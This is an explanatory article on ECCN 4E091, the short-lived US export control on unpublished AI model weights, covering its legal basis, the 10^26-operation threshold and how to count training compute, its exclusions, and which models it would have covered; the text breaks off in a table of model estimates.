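# ECCN 4E091: The US Export Control on Unpublished AI Model Weights, 2025–2026

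## What ECCN 4E091 was and the export law behind it

ECCN 4E091 was an entry on the Commerce Control List, which covers goods, software and technology whose export the US Commerce Department restricts. ECCN stands for Export Control Classification Number, the code for each entry. This entry covered the unpublished weights of very large AI models, those trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. The Commerce Department created it in January 2025, never enforced it, and removed it in November 2026.

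The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the control in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The diffusion rule was an interim final rule, which can take legal effect before the agency has heard public comments. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and tell its enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported in *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS formally repealed the rule eighteen months later, on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An alert published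 that day by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists 4E091 among the deleted provisions.

### How to read the export rules

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes BIS to keep a list of controlled items and forbid their export without permission. BIS does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An exporter first determines whether the item or activity is "subject to the EAR". If neither is, the exporter has no obligations under the regulations, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. If the item is subject to the EAR, the exporter then classifies it by checking for a matching entry on the Commerce Control List. An item with no matching entry gets the catch-all label EAR99, according to BIS's *The Commerce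 Control List*, and most EAR99 items can go to most places without a license.

The first character of an ECCN is its category. BIS (2012) lists ten, numbered 0 to 9, from nuclear materials to propulsion systems and space vehicles; category 4 is computers. The letter gives the product group, such as D for software or E for technology, and the last three digits identify the entry within that group. So 4A090 covers computers built around advanced AI chips, 4D090 covers their software, and 4E091 was an entry under computer technology.

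The letter E marks the entry as "technology", which in the EAR means, roughly, the information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a thing. BIS described AI models in the diffusion rule as software programs, but the entry covered the numbers that the program learns, not the program itself.

Each entry has a heading, license requirements, license exceptions and a list of the items controlled. For 4E091 all four were short. The heading covered the "parameters" (the entry's word for weights) of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, and the list of items just referred back to the heading. Most of the difficulty was in the notes underneath, where BIS defined how to count operations and which models to exclude.

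The license requirement applied to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. For example, a developer in California who copies a weights file to a server in Dublin makes an export, which BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines as a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner. BIS (2019) lists electronic transmission among the acts that people might not recognize as exports. If the Dublin office later sends the file to Mumbai, it makes a reexport, which BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines as a movement from one foreign country to another. If the company in Mumbai then gives the file to a different Indian company, it makes an in-country transfer, which BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. An exporter who had cleared the original export therefore could not assume that the later reexport and transfer needed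 no license.

BIS also treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". Because weights counted as technology, an engineer in Seattle could have exported a controlled weights file by giving a copy to a visiting foreign colleague. BIS limited the effect by exempting permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or in the partner countries named below.

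BIS wrote that the diffusion rule placed no new restrictions on access through applications or application programming interfaces (APIs), which is how most outside users reach such models. When a customer in Mumbai sends questions to a model running in California, the customer receives answers and the weights stay in California.

### Reasons for control, licenses and presumptions

BIS attaches one or more "reasons for control" to every entry. For most items, an exporter looks up the reason and the destination in a table called the Commerce Country Chart to see whether the shipment needs a license. Entry 4E091 had two reasons for control, regional stability and anti-terrorism.

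Regional stability controls cover items that could strengthen a country's military in ways that upset the balance of its region, and BIS already used them for advanced AI chips. For 4E091, BIS did not use the Commerce Country Chart for this control and instead required a license to export weights to any destination or transfer them within it. The anti-terrorism control applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea. The regional stability control already covered those three countries, so the anti-terrorism control only gave BIS a separate ground for requiring a license there.

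A license is permission that BIS grants on application. BIS's *License Exceptions* (2023) defines a license exception as an authorization to export or reexport, under stated conditions, an item that would otherwise need a license. These authorizations are already written into the regulations, so an exporter who meets the conditions doesn't have to apply. The only exception available for 4E091 was License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), which BIS created in the same rule.

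A presumption matters only once an exporter has applied for a license. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows a good reason to grant the license, and under a presumption of approval, BIS grants it unless there is a good reason to refuse. Case-by-case review falls between the two. BIS can change the review policy for an item without changing the license requirement. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), for example, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. Exporters of those chips still had to apply, but were more likely to get a license. For model weights, BIS set a presumption of denial if the end user or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside a short list of destinations.

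### The listed destinations and Country Group D:5

That list was in paragraph (a) of supplement no. 5 to part 740 of the EAR. It named the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said it selected them because each one's government had taken measures to keep advanced technology from being diverted, and because each had an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI in ways that served the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies.

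The list included only ten of the European Union's 27 members. Poland, Austria and Portugal were not on it, and neither were Israel, India, Singapore or Switzerland.

The most restricted destinations were those in Country Group D:5, which Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) calls "U.S. Arms Embargoed Countries". The group includes China, and Morrison Foerster note that China includes Hong Kong for export purposes. Macau is not in the group, but the diffusion rule treated it the same way.

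Most countries fell between these two groups. BIS gave them their own, fairly elaborate, treatment for chips but mostly not for weights. An end user headquartered in Switzerland faced the same presumption of denial as one headquartered in China. Country Group D:5 mattered for weights chiefly because it limited where they could be kept. A company from a listed destination could use License Exception AIA to keep weights in many other countries if the facility was secure enough, but never in a D:5 country or Macau.

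The control depended on a company's headquarters as well as its location because a purchase by a foreign subsidiary can hide the real buyer. BIS cited press and other open-source reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. It had applied a headquarters test to those chips since November 2023 and, according to Crowell & Moring, confirmed in May 2026 that this older test still applied.

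### What model weights are

An AI model consists of an architecture and a very large set of numbers. The architecture is an arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Programmers write it in ordinary computer code. The numbers are called weights because they determine how much each intermediate result counts toward the next one.

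Before training, the numbers in a model produce close to meaningless output. During training, the developer feeds large amounts of data through the model while an optimization algorithm measures how good the outputs are and adjusts the numbers a little at a time to improve the outputs. The weights are the final numbers. The control list entry called them "parameters" and defined a parameter as any value learned during training.

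BIS gave the example of a single layer of a model that connects I input units to O output units, with every input linked to every output. Each link has its own weight, so the layer has I × O weights. With 200 inputs and 100 outputs, that makes 20,000. A leading model has many layers, most of them far larger, but training still produces a set of numbers that someone can save to a disk.

### Why BIS wanted to control them

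BIS based its case on the difference between a model's weights and its architecture and supporting code. Developers often publish the architecture and code, and where they do not, a competitor may be able to reverse-engineer them more easily than it could train new weights. A hostile intelligence service might well obtain them whatever the United States does. But they produce nothing useful without the weights, and the service would need thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more to train its own weights for an advanced model. BIS therefore considered both the finished weights and the means of making them worth controlling.

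The same rule put a worldwide license requirement on the advanced chips used to train such models. License exceptions, approvals for trusted data centers and national computing-power quotas eased this requirement for countries outside Country Group D:5 and Macau.

Weights are expensive to make, but copying them takes only basic computer equipment. A single stolen copy can be sent anywhere in the world immediately, whereas smuggling enough chips for a large cluster means moving thousands of physical objects. BIS used the ease of copying and moving weights to justify requiring a license even for recipients it trusted. It argued that some risk of theft remained when a vetted company held the weights in an allied country with strong export controls.

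Having the weights also makes it easier to remove the developer's safeguards. Companies that build advanced models usually add these so that a chatbot will refuse, for example, to help design a biological weapon. Someone who uses the model through the company's service has to get past the safeguards from outside. Once someone has the weights, no one can take the model back. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organization that obtains an advanced model's weights and potentially gains permanent access to everything the model can do. It called the potential risks from even one diversion "extreme", and this was its main reason for reviewing license applications so strictly.

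The harms it had in mind came largely from two government assessments published in 2024. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, had judged that AI models could

- enable advanced military and intelligence applications,
- make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction,
- support powerful offensive cyber operations, and
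- assist in human rights violations, for instance through mass surveillance.

The Department of Homeland Security had reached a similar view on weapons of mass destruction, for states and for other groups. BIS added that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could supply protocols and help with troubleshooting, where an amateur would otherwise get stuck. It also said that direct access to weights might let an attacker build AI agents capable of advanced cyberattacks. For military uses, BIS cited the findings behind its first AI chip controls, from October 2022. According to those findings, foreign armed forces would use advanced AI for faster and more accurate decisions, for planning and logistics, and for autonomous systems used in electronic warfare, radar and jamming. Security services would use it to monitor and track citizens.

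Much of this was a forecast. BIS wrote that existing models had "shown concerning capabilities" and that government experts expected the next generation, which it identified by the amount of computation used in training, to significantly lower the barriers to dangerous activities. The point about copying does not depend on the forecast, because it follows from what a weights file is. But the fact that a theft cannot be undone is a strong reason for control only if the stolen model is dangerous, and BIS was relying on expert judgment about the danger of models that mostly did not exist yet.

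BIS hoped to give governments and developers time to study each new generation of models and work out safety measures before the weights spread around the world. It did not want to keep advanced models entirely within the United States, because it expected them to bring benefits in health care, education and climate research, and it thought American developers might need to store weights abroad to serve foreign customers well. It also assumed that foreign developers would keep producing more powerful models, so controls on models behind the frontier would achieve little.

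## Counting a model's training operations

An exporter of unpublished weights first had to work out how many operations had gone into training the model. The threshold was 10^26. BIS explained how to count operations in the notes to the entry, in supplement no. 1 to part 774. Three technical notes defined "parameters" and "operations" and covered training data generated by other models. Two further notes excluded some models because of what was already public.

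### What counted as an operation

BIS counted biases as parameters, along with weights in the narrow sense. A bias is a number that the model adds to a result, whereas a weight is a number it multiplies by. Settings that developers choose, such as the number of layers, were not parameters because they are not learned in training. The threshold applied to training operations rather than model size, so a fairly small model could reach it if trained on an enormous amount of data, and a huge one could fall short if trained briefly.

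The count covered the mathematical operations used in pre-training and in any later training. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large body of it. Later training, such as fine-tuning, uses smaller and more selective data to make the model follow instructions or do particular tasks well. The exporter added the operations from every stage, so further training could only raise a model's total. On the plain wording, a model could be outside the control after pre-training and inside it after fine-tuning, no matter who did the fine-tuning. A customer who received weights just under the threshold could have pushed them over it by fine-tuning them.

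BIS did not count operations spent collecting and curating training data. Curation can take a lot of computation, such as when a developer uses a small model to score billions of web pages and discards the poor ones. But a developer who had a model rewrite those pages was generating new data, which a separate rule covered. Operations spent answering users' questions also did not count, because they are not training.

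### Estimating from parameters and data

BIS illustrated the count with a single layer that has N weights and no biases. For each piece of training data, the layer first calculates its output in a step called the forward pass. Each weight takes part in one "multiply-accumulate", in which the computer multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations per weight, so the forward pass takes 2N operations.

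The backward pass then works out how to adjust the weights. It takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, 4N, because the algorithm calculates how the error depends on both the layer's weights and its inputs. The algorithm uses the second result to carry the correction back to earlier layers. Each piece of data therefore takes 6N operations in total, and a data set of D pieces takes 6ND. For a layer with 20,000 weights, that is 120,000 operations for each piece of data.

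The same formula gives a good first estimate for a whole language model. D is then the number of tokens, the words and parts of words into which developers divide text. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

That is 4% under the threshold. If the developer uses another 5 × 10^24 operations on later training, the total reaches 1.01 × 10^26 and the entry covers the model. Training on about two trillion more tokens, a twentieth of the original data, would take that many extra operations.

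The formula is too rough to rely on this close to the threshold because it counts only calculations that involve a weight. Language models also compare each token with the earlier tokens in a passage, a step called attention, and part of that work involves no weights. That part grows with the length of the passage and can add a few percent or more to the total. BIS told exporters to count all the steps in training, so a developer whose formula gave 9.6 × 10^25 operations would have needed a fuller calculation before treating the model as uncontrolled, even without the later training.

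The formula can also give far too high a number if N includes every parameter in a "mixture of experts" model. Many large models use this design, which processes each token with only some of the weights. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, the right value of N is 100 billion. BIS did not discuss this design, but it said to count the operations that training requires, and weights that aren't used for a token add no operations for that token.

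### Estimating from chips and time

The other method starts from the equipment:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into training the model. The rest is lost while chips wait for data, exchange results or stand idle after a breakdown. BIS did not include this method in the notes, but a developer could use it as a check. It is often the only method available to an outsider who knows the size of a data center but not the details of the model.

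A cluster of 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, would perform 2 × 10^19 useful operations a second at 40% utilization. It would reach 10^26 operations in five million seconds, or about 58 days. The model in the earlier example would take about 56 days to pre-train on this cluster and three more for its later training.

The answer depends heavily on utilization. A 58-day run comes to about 8.8 × 10^25 operations at 35% utilization and 1.13 × 10^26 at 45%. An outsider would rarely know utilization well enough to tell whether a model like this crossed the 10^26 threshold, but the developer should know from its own records.

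Even the developer would have had to decide which operations to include. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. BIS wanted a count of the operations required "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". This seems to mean that exporters should count only the operations that the mathematics of training requires. If so, the repeated calculations would not count, and a log of every operation the chips performed would overstate the total.

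The chip method also makes it possible to compare the threshold with the same rule's chip quotas. BIS measured chips by "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If the chips in the example reach their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, each scores 16,000 and the whole cluster scores 800 million. The standard quota for a country that was neither a listed destination nor in Country Group D:5 was 790 million in total for 2025 to 2027, which would have covered slightly less than one such cluster.

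BIS allowed vetted data center operators much more, up to 5.064 billion for each company in each country by 2027. It estimated that a cluster at this limit would be about a year behind the one needed for the most advanced models. On the same assumptions, a cluster at the limit would reach 10^26 operations in about nine days. BIS was therefore planning for a time when even a developer a generation behind the frontier could easily pass the threshold, but the threshold in the entry was fixed.

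### Training data from other models

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is generated by other models. This could have left a large gap in the control. A developer could have spent 8 × 10^25 operations on one model, used it to write training text for a second, and reported only the operations spent on the second. Neither model would have reached the threshold, although the second would have benefited from the computation spent on both.

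BIS covered model-generated training data in the third technical note. If more than 10% of a model's training operations involved unpublished data from a single data-generating model, the exporter had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the exporter had to add the operations used to train that model.

For example, a developer trains a "student" model with 100 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^25 operations. A "teacher" model with 400 billion parameters, trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, wrote 10 trillion of those tokens. Generating text needs only forward passes, which take about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so the teacher's text adds 8 × 10^24 operations.

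| Share of the student's training on the teacher's unpublished text | Teacher's weights | Student's total |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | Unpublished | 3 × 10^25 |
| 20% | Published | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 20% | Unpublished | 1.18 × 10^26 |

Almost all of the increase in the last row comes from the teacher's own training operations, which are all added when the share passes 10%. A developer could not avoid this increase by dividing data generation among several versions of one teacher, because BIS treated different checkpoints (copies saved during training) and fine-tuned variants as a single model. If several unpublished models supplied the data, the exporter added only the largest of their training operation totals. BIS also did not allow any training operation to be counted twice.

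The note did not make clear whether the shares of data from several teacher models should be added together. If two unrelated teachers each supplied 6% of the data, neither exceeded the 10% threshold alone, but their combined 12% did. The note's opening sentence concerned a single model, which suggests that the shares were not added, but the later sentence about multiple models could cover their combined share.

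Already published text did not count toward the 10%, even if it came from a model with unpublished weights. This was probably unavoidable, since the web contains a lot of chatbot text and a developer collecting it usually cannot tell which model wrote it. But it also let a developer leave the teacher model out of the count by publishing the synthetic data.

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" model. The notes did not use the word, but they plainly covered the common form, in which the student trains on text that the teacher generated. In another form, the student trains on ordinary human text and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Those probabilities are arguably also data that the teacher generated, in which case the same rule applied, but BIS did not address this.

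Reinforcement learning raises a similar question because the model in effect produces its own training data. It attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces what worked. Once such data accounted for more than 10% of the training operations, the exporter had to count the operations used to produce it. Below 10%, it was less clear whether those operations counted. The synthetic data rule did not add them, but the general definition covered all the steps of later training, and producing the attempts is arguably one of them.

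### What the notes left open

The notes did not mention abandoned training runs. If a run failed and the developer deleted its weights, none of that training was in the weights it later exported, so the natural reading is that the failed run's operations did not count. The same goes for small trial runs before the main one.

A run that the developer rewinds is harder to classify, and BIS gave no rule for it. Suppose something goes wrong on day 40 and the developer resumes from a checkpoint saved on day 35. The five lost days were part of pre-training but had no direct effect on the final weights. On the 50,000-chip cluster, they come to about 8.6 × 10^24 operations, more than enough to put the model in the earlier example over the threshold.

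The rule also did not specify how to count operations for merged models, which developers make by averaging or otherwise combining the weights of several models. If two models began as copies of the same pre-trained model, counting the shared pre-training twice would make little sense, and the ban on double counting in the synthetic data note supports counting it once. But if a developer merged two models that it had trained separately with 6 × 10^25 operations each, adding the totals would give 1.2 × 10^26, and the merged model would be controlled even though neither original model was. The definition could be read to require adding them, since both sets of operations helped produce the final weights, but it did not clearly do so.

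Numerical precision was less of a problem. Developers can train a model with 32-bit, 16-bit, 8-bit or even shorter numbers, and shorter numbers are faster to process but less exact. BIS adjusted for this when it measured chips, scoring 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second the same as 300 trillion 16-bit operations. The definition of training operations had no such adjustment, so an 8-bit multiplication counted as much as a 16-bit one. If a developer switched to 8-bit training and its chips ran twice as fast at the same utilization, it would reach the threshold in 29 days instead of 58.

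Developers can also quantize a model after training, which means reducing the precision of its weights to make the file smaller. This doesn't change how many operations went into training the model. In a note on weights produced abroad, BIS stated that quantized versions remained covered.

### Where the figure of 10^26 came from

The 10^26 figure had appeared fifteen months earlier in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4.2 of the order, in the Federal Register (2023), instructed the Commerce Department to make companies report their work on powerful "dual-use foundation models". The reports were to cover training plans, who owned and held the weights, how the company protected them, and the results of safety tests. The department was to decide which models required reports. Until it did, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations",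 which are two kinds of computer arithmetic.

In the diffusion rule, BIS quoted the order's definition of model weights. It also set the threshold for its worldwide license requirement at 10^26 operations, the same number the order had used as a provisional threshold for reporting, but did not credit the number to the order. As reasons, BIS gave the experts' forecast about the next generation of models and the fact that models below 10^26 were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers.

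The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. BIS named such models among its examples of the danger but gave them no separate threshold in 4E091. A biology model trained with 10^24 operations would have been subject to reporting under the order, but its developer could have exported the weights without a license under this entry.

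The order applied to models trained with "greater than" 10^26 operations. BIS wrote "more than" at one point in the preamble to the diffusion rule, but "10^26 or more" two pages later and in the entry itself. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* has "more than", while a law firm's client summary on JD Supra quotes the entry. The entry was the binding text, so it covered a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations, though in practice nobody can estimate training operations precisely enough for this to matter.

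President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, a week after the diffusion rule took effect. The threshold in 4E091 remained in place because BIS had set it by regulation under the Export Control Reform Act, independently of the order.

### Why BIS used computation as a measure of capability

BIS was worried about what a model could do, and it counted training operations as a "reasonable proxy" for performance. It relied on research showing that a model's performance depends largely on how many parameters it has, how much data it learns from and how much computation goes into training it. Researchers disagreed about whether a developer with a fixed amount of computation should put more of it into parameters or into data. But they generally agreed that, for a given architecture, more computation goes with better performance. Counting operations let BIS avoid taking a side,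 because the total rises with both parameters and data.

Counting operations also helped companies plan because, according to BIS, developers of advanced models set a "compute budget" before training starts. A company could tell from that budget whether a model was likely to need a license, and arrange where to train and store it. If the rule had relied on a test of the finished model, the company would have found out only after training.

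The weak point is the condition "for a given architecture". Developers keep improving their architectures and training methods, so the same number of operations produces a better model each year. BIS acknowledged something close to this elsewhere in the rule, when it attributed the lead of the best unpublished models over the best published ones partly to secret improvements in algorithms that got more capability out of the same computation. If BIS was right, two models with the same count could differ considerably in capability, and a fixed threshold would let through increasingly capable models over time. How far this happened with real models is a separate question. BIS said that better measures might become available and that it would consider them.

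In 2026, the federal government tried a different approach for a different purpose. Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to assess how advanced models might be used in cyber attack and defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order sets up a classified benchmarking process to identify "covered frontier models", as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported, and has the National Security Agency decide which models qualify. Benchmarks measure capability more directly than a count of operations, and they can catch a dangerous model that took little compute to train. But a developer that cannot see the tests cannot easily predict whether its next model will qualify.

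## Models excluded because of what was already public

A model trained with 10^26 or more operations could still fall outside the entry because of what anyone could already download. Two notes to the entry contained three exclusions: published weights, published weights that someone had trained a little further, and some "closed" models, whose developers had not published the weights. A closed model was excluded if its training took fewer operations than would be needed to match the best published model.

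### Published weights

Note 1 began by restating a general rule. Published technology and software are not subject to the EAR, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *The Parting Blow*, so published weights would have been free of the control even without the note. Weights counted as published if they met the definition in § 734.7(a), which requires that the public can get them without restriction. The exclusion had no upper limit on training operations, so it would have covered even a published model trained with 10^27 operations.

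Developers did not need a license to publish weights, either. A company could have posted the weights of a new model over the threshold on a public website, although it would have needed a license to send the same file privately to a single Swiss customer. BIS's security guidelines for approved data centers also exempt the intentional publication of weights, data or code. The exemption is at the end of the guidelines, which are reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of most of the rule.

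The exclusion applied to a particular set of weights, not to a product or brand. If a developer published one version of a model and kept the next one private, the private version needed its own exclusion. Opening a model to the public through a website or an API did not count as publishing its weights. The notes did not specify whether weights released under a license with conditions, such as a ban on some commercial uses, counted as published.

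BIS gave practical reasons for not controlling published weights. Small research groups used them to study safety and defenses against cyberattacks, and small companies had built products on them, including many of the leading translation applications. BIS judged that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now". In January 2025 it also knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the exclusion did not yet exempt any known model.

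### Published weights with further training

A company that fine-tunes a published model on its own data produces new weights, which it may want to keep private. The ordinary count of training operations included those used to train the original model, so even brief fine-tuning of a published model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have produced an unpublished model over the threshold.

Note 1 excluded models derived from published ones, up to a limit on the additional training. The limit was the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25% of the training operations "defined in Note 2".

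The preamble to the diffusion rule gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25 operations, but the entry, which was the binding text, gives 2.5 × 10^25. ArentFox Schiff and Perkins Coie both use the entry's figure. The difference would have mattered to a developer that had read only the preamble and added, say, 2.2 × 10^25 operations to a large published model.

BIS called this a "relatively small amount" of additional training. It is small compared with training a frontier model but very large compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The 50,000-chip cluster in the example above would take about two weeks to perform 2.5 × 10^25 operations, which is enough to train a model with 400 billion parameters on about ten trillion more tokens.

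It is harder to tell what the 25% is a share of, because the entry had two notes numbered 2 and law firms read the cross-reference differently. One was a technical note that defined "operations". The other, directly after Note 1, contained the exclusion for closed models and referred to the number of operations needed to match the best published model (the "Note 2 figure"). Perkins Coie took the 25% as a share of total training operations, which fits the technical note. ArentFox Schiff took it as a share of the operations used to train the most advanced published model, which is close to the Note 2 figure.

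The wording gives some support to Perkins Coie, since the technical note is the one that actually defines training operations. But the arithmetic favors the Note 2 figure. On that reading:

further-training limit = the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 and 0.25 × the Note 2 figure

The two amounts are equal when the Note 2 figure is 10^26, the same as the threshold in the entry's heading. The fixed amount applied below that point and the percentage above it.

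| Note 2 figure | 25% of it | Limit on further training |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |

This is unlikely to be a coincidence. With the preamble's figure of 2 × 10^25, the amounts would be equal at 8 × 10^25, a number with no other role in the rule. BIS also used different wording when it meant a share of a particular model's training. The data center guidelines, as AGORA reproduces them, let approved operators fine-tune a controlled model with up to 25% of the training operations "of the original AI model".

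Whether the entry covers a model could depend on which figure the 25% refers to. Suppose the best published model took 2 × 10^26 operations, the Note 2 figure is also 2 × 10^26, and a company adds 6 × 10^25 operations of its own. If the 25% refers to the Note 2 figure, the limit is 5 × 10^25 and the entry covers the new model. If it refers to the new model's total of 2.6 × 10^26, the limit is 6.5 × 10^25 and the model is excluded.

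A model that exceeded the limit was controlled only if its total training also reached 10^26 operations. A published model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could have received another 4 × 10^25 operations of training and stayed below that threshold. While the fixed amount applied, the exclusion changed whether a model was controlled only if the published original had taken at least 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

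A developer presumably could not avoid the limit by splitting the training into several smaller rounds, because the note concerned the additional training used to derive a model from published weights. That most naturally means all training since those weights were published. The developer could, however, have published an intermediate version and started again from there, though its competitors would then have had that version too.

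The notes were less clear about how the 10% test for synthetic data applied to additional training on text from another company's closed model. Suppose the published original took 2 × 10^26 operations and the fine-tuning took 10^25, all on such text. That is under 5% of the new model's total but 100% of the additional training. The technical note refers just to "operations", which suggests the total. On that reading, the exporter would not have had to add the closed model's training operations.

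### Closed models behind the best published one

Note 2 applied to models that had never been public in any form. It excluded a closed model if its training took fewer operations than would be needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one. This threshold was based on the most efficient published training methods, and capability meant performance on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model's weights if they could download a better model.

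This made the threshold movable:

effective threshold = the higher of 10^26 and the Note 2 figure

When the best published model could be matched with 6 × 10^25 operations, Note 2 excluded only models that were already under the 10^26 threshold. If someone had then published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, every closed model between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 would have dropped out of the entry that day. The note made no distinction by the publisher's nationality, so a Chinese developer could have raised the American threshold by publishing such a model online.

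The Note 2 threshold could rise, but BIS wrote that it should not decrease as training methods improved, in order "to provide certainty". If better methods had later reduced the compute needed to match that published model from 3 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would have stayed at 3 × 10^26, and an exporter whose closed model had been excluded from the control could have relied on it staying excluded.

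The examples below assume that the best published model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, that the Note 2 figure is also 2 × 10^26, and that the 25% refers to that figure.

| Model | Total operations | Covered by the entry? |
|---|---|---|
| The best published model | 2 × 10^26 | No |
| The same model with 4 × 10^25 of private further training | 2.4 × 10^26 | No |
| The same model with 6 × 10^25 of private further training | 2.6 × 10^26 | Yes |
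| A closed model trained from scratch | 1.5 × 10^26 | No |
| A closed model trained from scratch | 2.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

A company that built on published weights could therefore end up with a larger uncontrolled model than a company that started from nothing.

In the preamble, BIS described the exclusion as one for closed models "less powerful" than the most powerful published model, but the entry compared operations rather than capability. Suppose a developer finds a much more efficient way to train and publishes both the method and the resulting weights. The new model takes only 5 × 10^25 operations to match an older closed model that took 3 × 10^26. Anyone can now download an equally capable model, but because matching it takes only 5 × 10^25 operations, the older model stays under control unless an earlier published model had already raised the limit enough to exclude it.

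The note could also err in the other direction, by excluding a model well ahead of anything public. If the Note 2 figure was 3 × 10^26 operations, a company with better, secret methods could have trained such a model with 2 × 10^26. BIS thought that closed developers had methods like these. The exclusion also applied regardless of the type of model. A closed biology model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have been excluded at the same time as a chatbot trained with that many, even if the best published model performed poorly at biology.

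### What an exporter would have had to estimate

To find the Note 2 figure, someone first had to decide which published model was the most advanced. BIS did not name the benchmarks or say how to weight them, and a model that leads on mathematics may trail on coding or languages. Old benchmarks do little to separate the best models, which all score near the maximum on them.

The next step was to estimate how many operations it would take to match that model with the most efficient published methods. The model's own training count was only a rough guide. The number needed was lower than that count if the developer had wasted computation, and higher if the developer had published the weights but kept an efficient method secret, since others would have to use less efficient methods.

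In practice, exporters had to extrapolate. Suppose a model trained with the best published methods and 5 × 10^25 operations scores 60 on some combined benchmark, and the most advanced published model scores 70. If each doubling of operations adds 5 points, matching the published model takes two doublings, or 2 × 10^26 operations. If each doubling adds 6 points, it takes about 1.6 × 10^26, and if each adds 4, about 2.8 × 10^26. A closed model trained with 1.8 × 10^26 operations would have been outside the entry if each doubling added 4 or 5 points, but inside it if each added 6, and the exporter could rarely have told from published research which rate was right. Because the figure could not fall, the exporter would also have had to check whether an earlier published model had already set it higher.

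A developer that had further trained a published model needed the same estimate if it had used more than 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations and was relying on the 25% limit.

### The classification procedure

Note 2 gave exporters two ways to find out whether a closed model was excluded. They could classify the model themselves, relying on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tested advanced models. Or they could send BIS a classification request under §§ 748.1 and 748.3 of the EAR, the ordinary procedure for asking which entry covers an item.

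The note added that exporters could use the technical opinions "should such opinions have been published", so BIS was not promising to publish any. On a strict reading, an exporter had to base its self-classification on an official document rather than its own estimate. But the preamble said that self-classification "may rely on" the guidance or an opinion, which leaves room for a company's own analysis, though a company whose analysis was wrong would have exported controlled weights without a license.

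The preamble referred exporters to BIS's website for the guidance. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had answers to questions about chip quotas and data center approvals, and a table of country quotas, last updated on 10 February. It had no Note 2 figure, list of benchmarks or link to a technical opinion. By then BIS had said that it would not enforce the rule, so it had little reason to add them. Without guidance or an opinion, the safe course for an exporter would have been to submit a classification request, which would have left BIS to work out the figure itself.

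## Which real models the test would have caught

Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the only model that outside estimates put clearly over 10^26 operations by the middle of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how much computation developers use, estimated that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train, based on the training time, the chips xAI had, and public statements by the company and Musk. Grok-3 would fall below the threshold only if that estimate were more than four times too high.

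### Models released by mid-2025

Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 operations. It gave figures for 25 of them, and these were the eight highest:

| Model | Estimated training operations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision |
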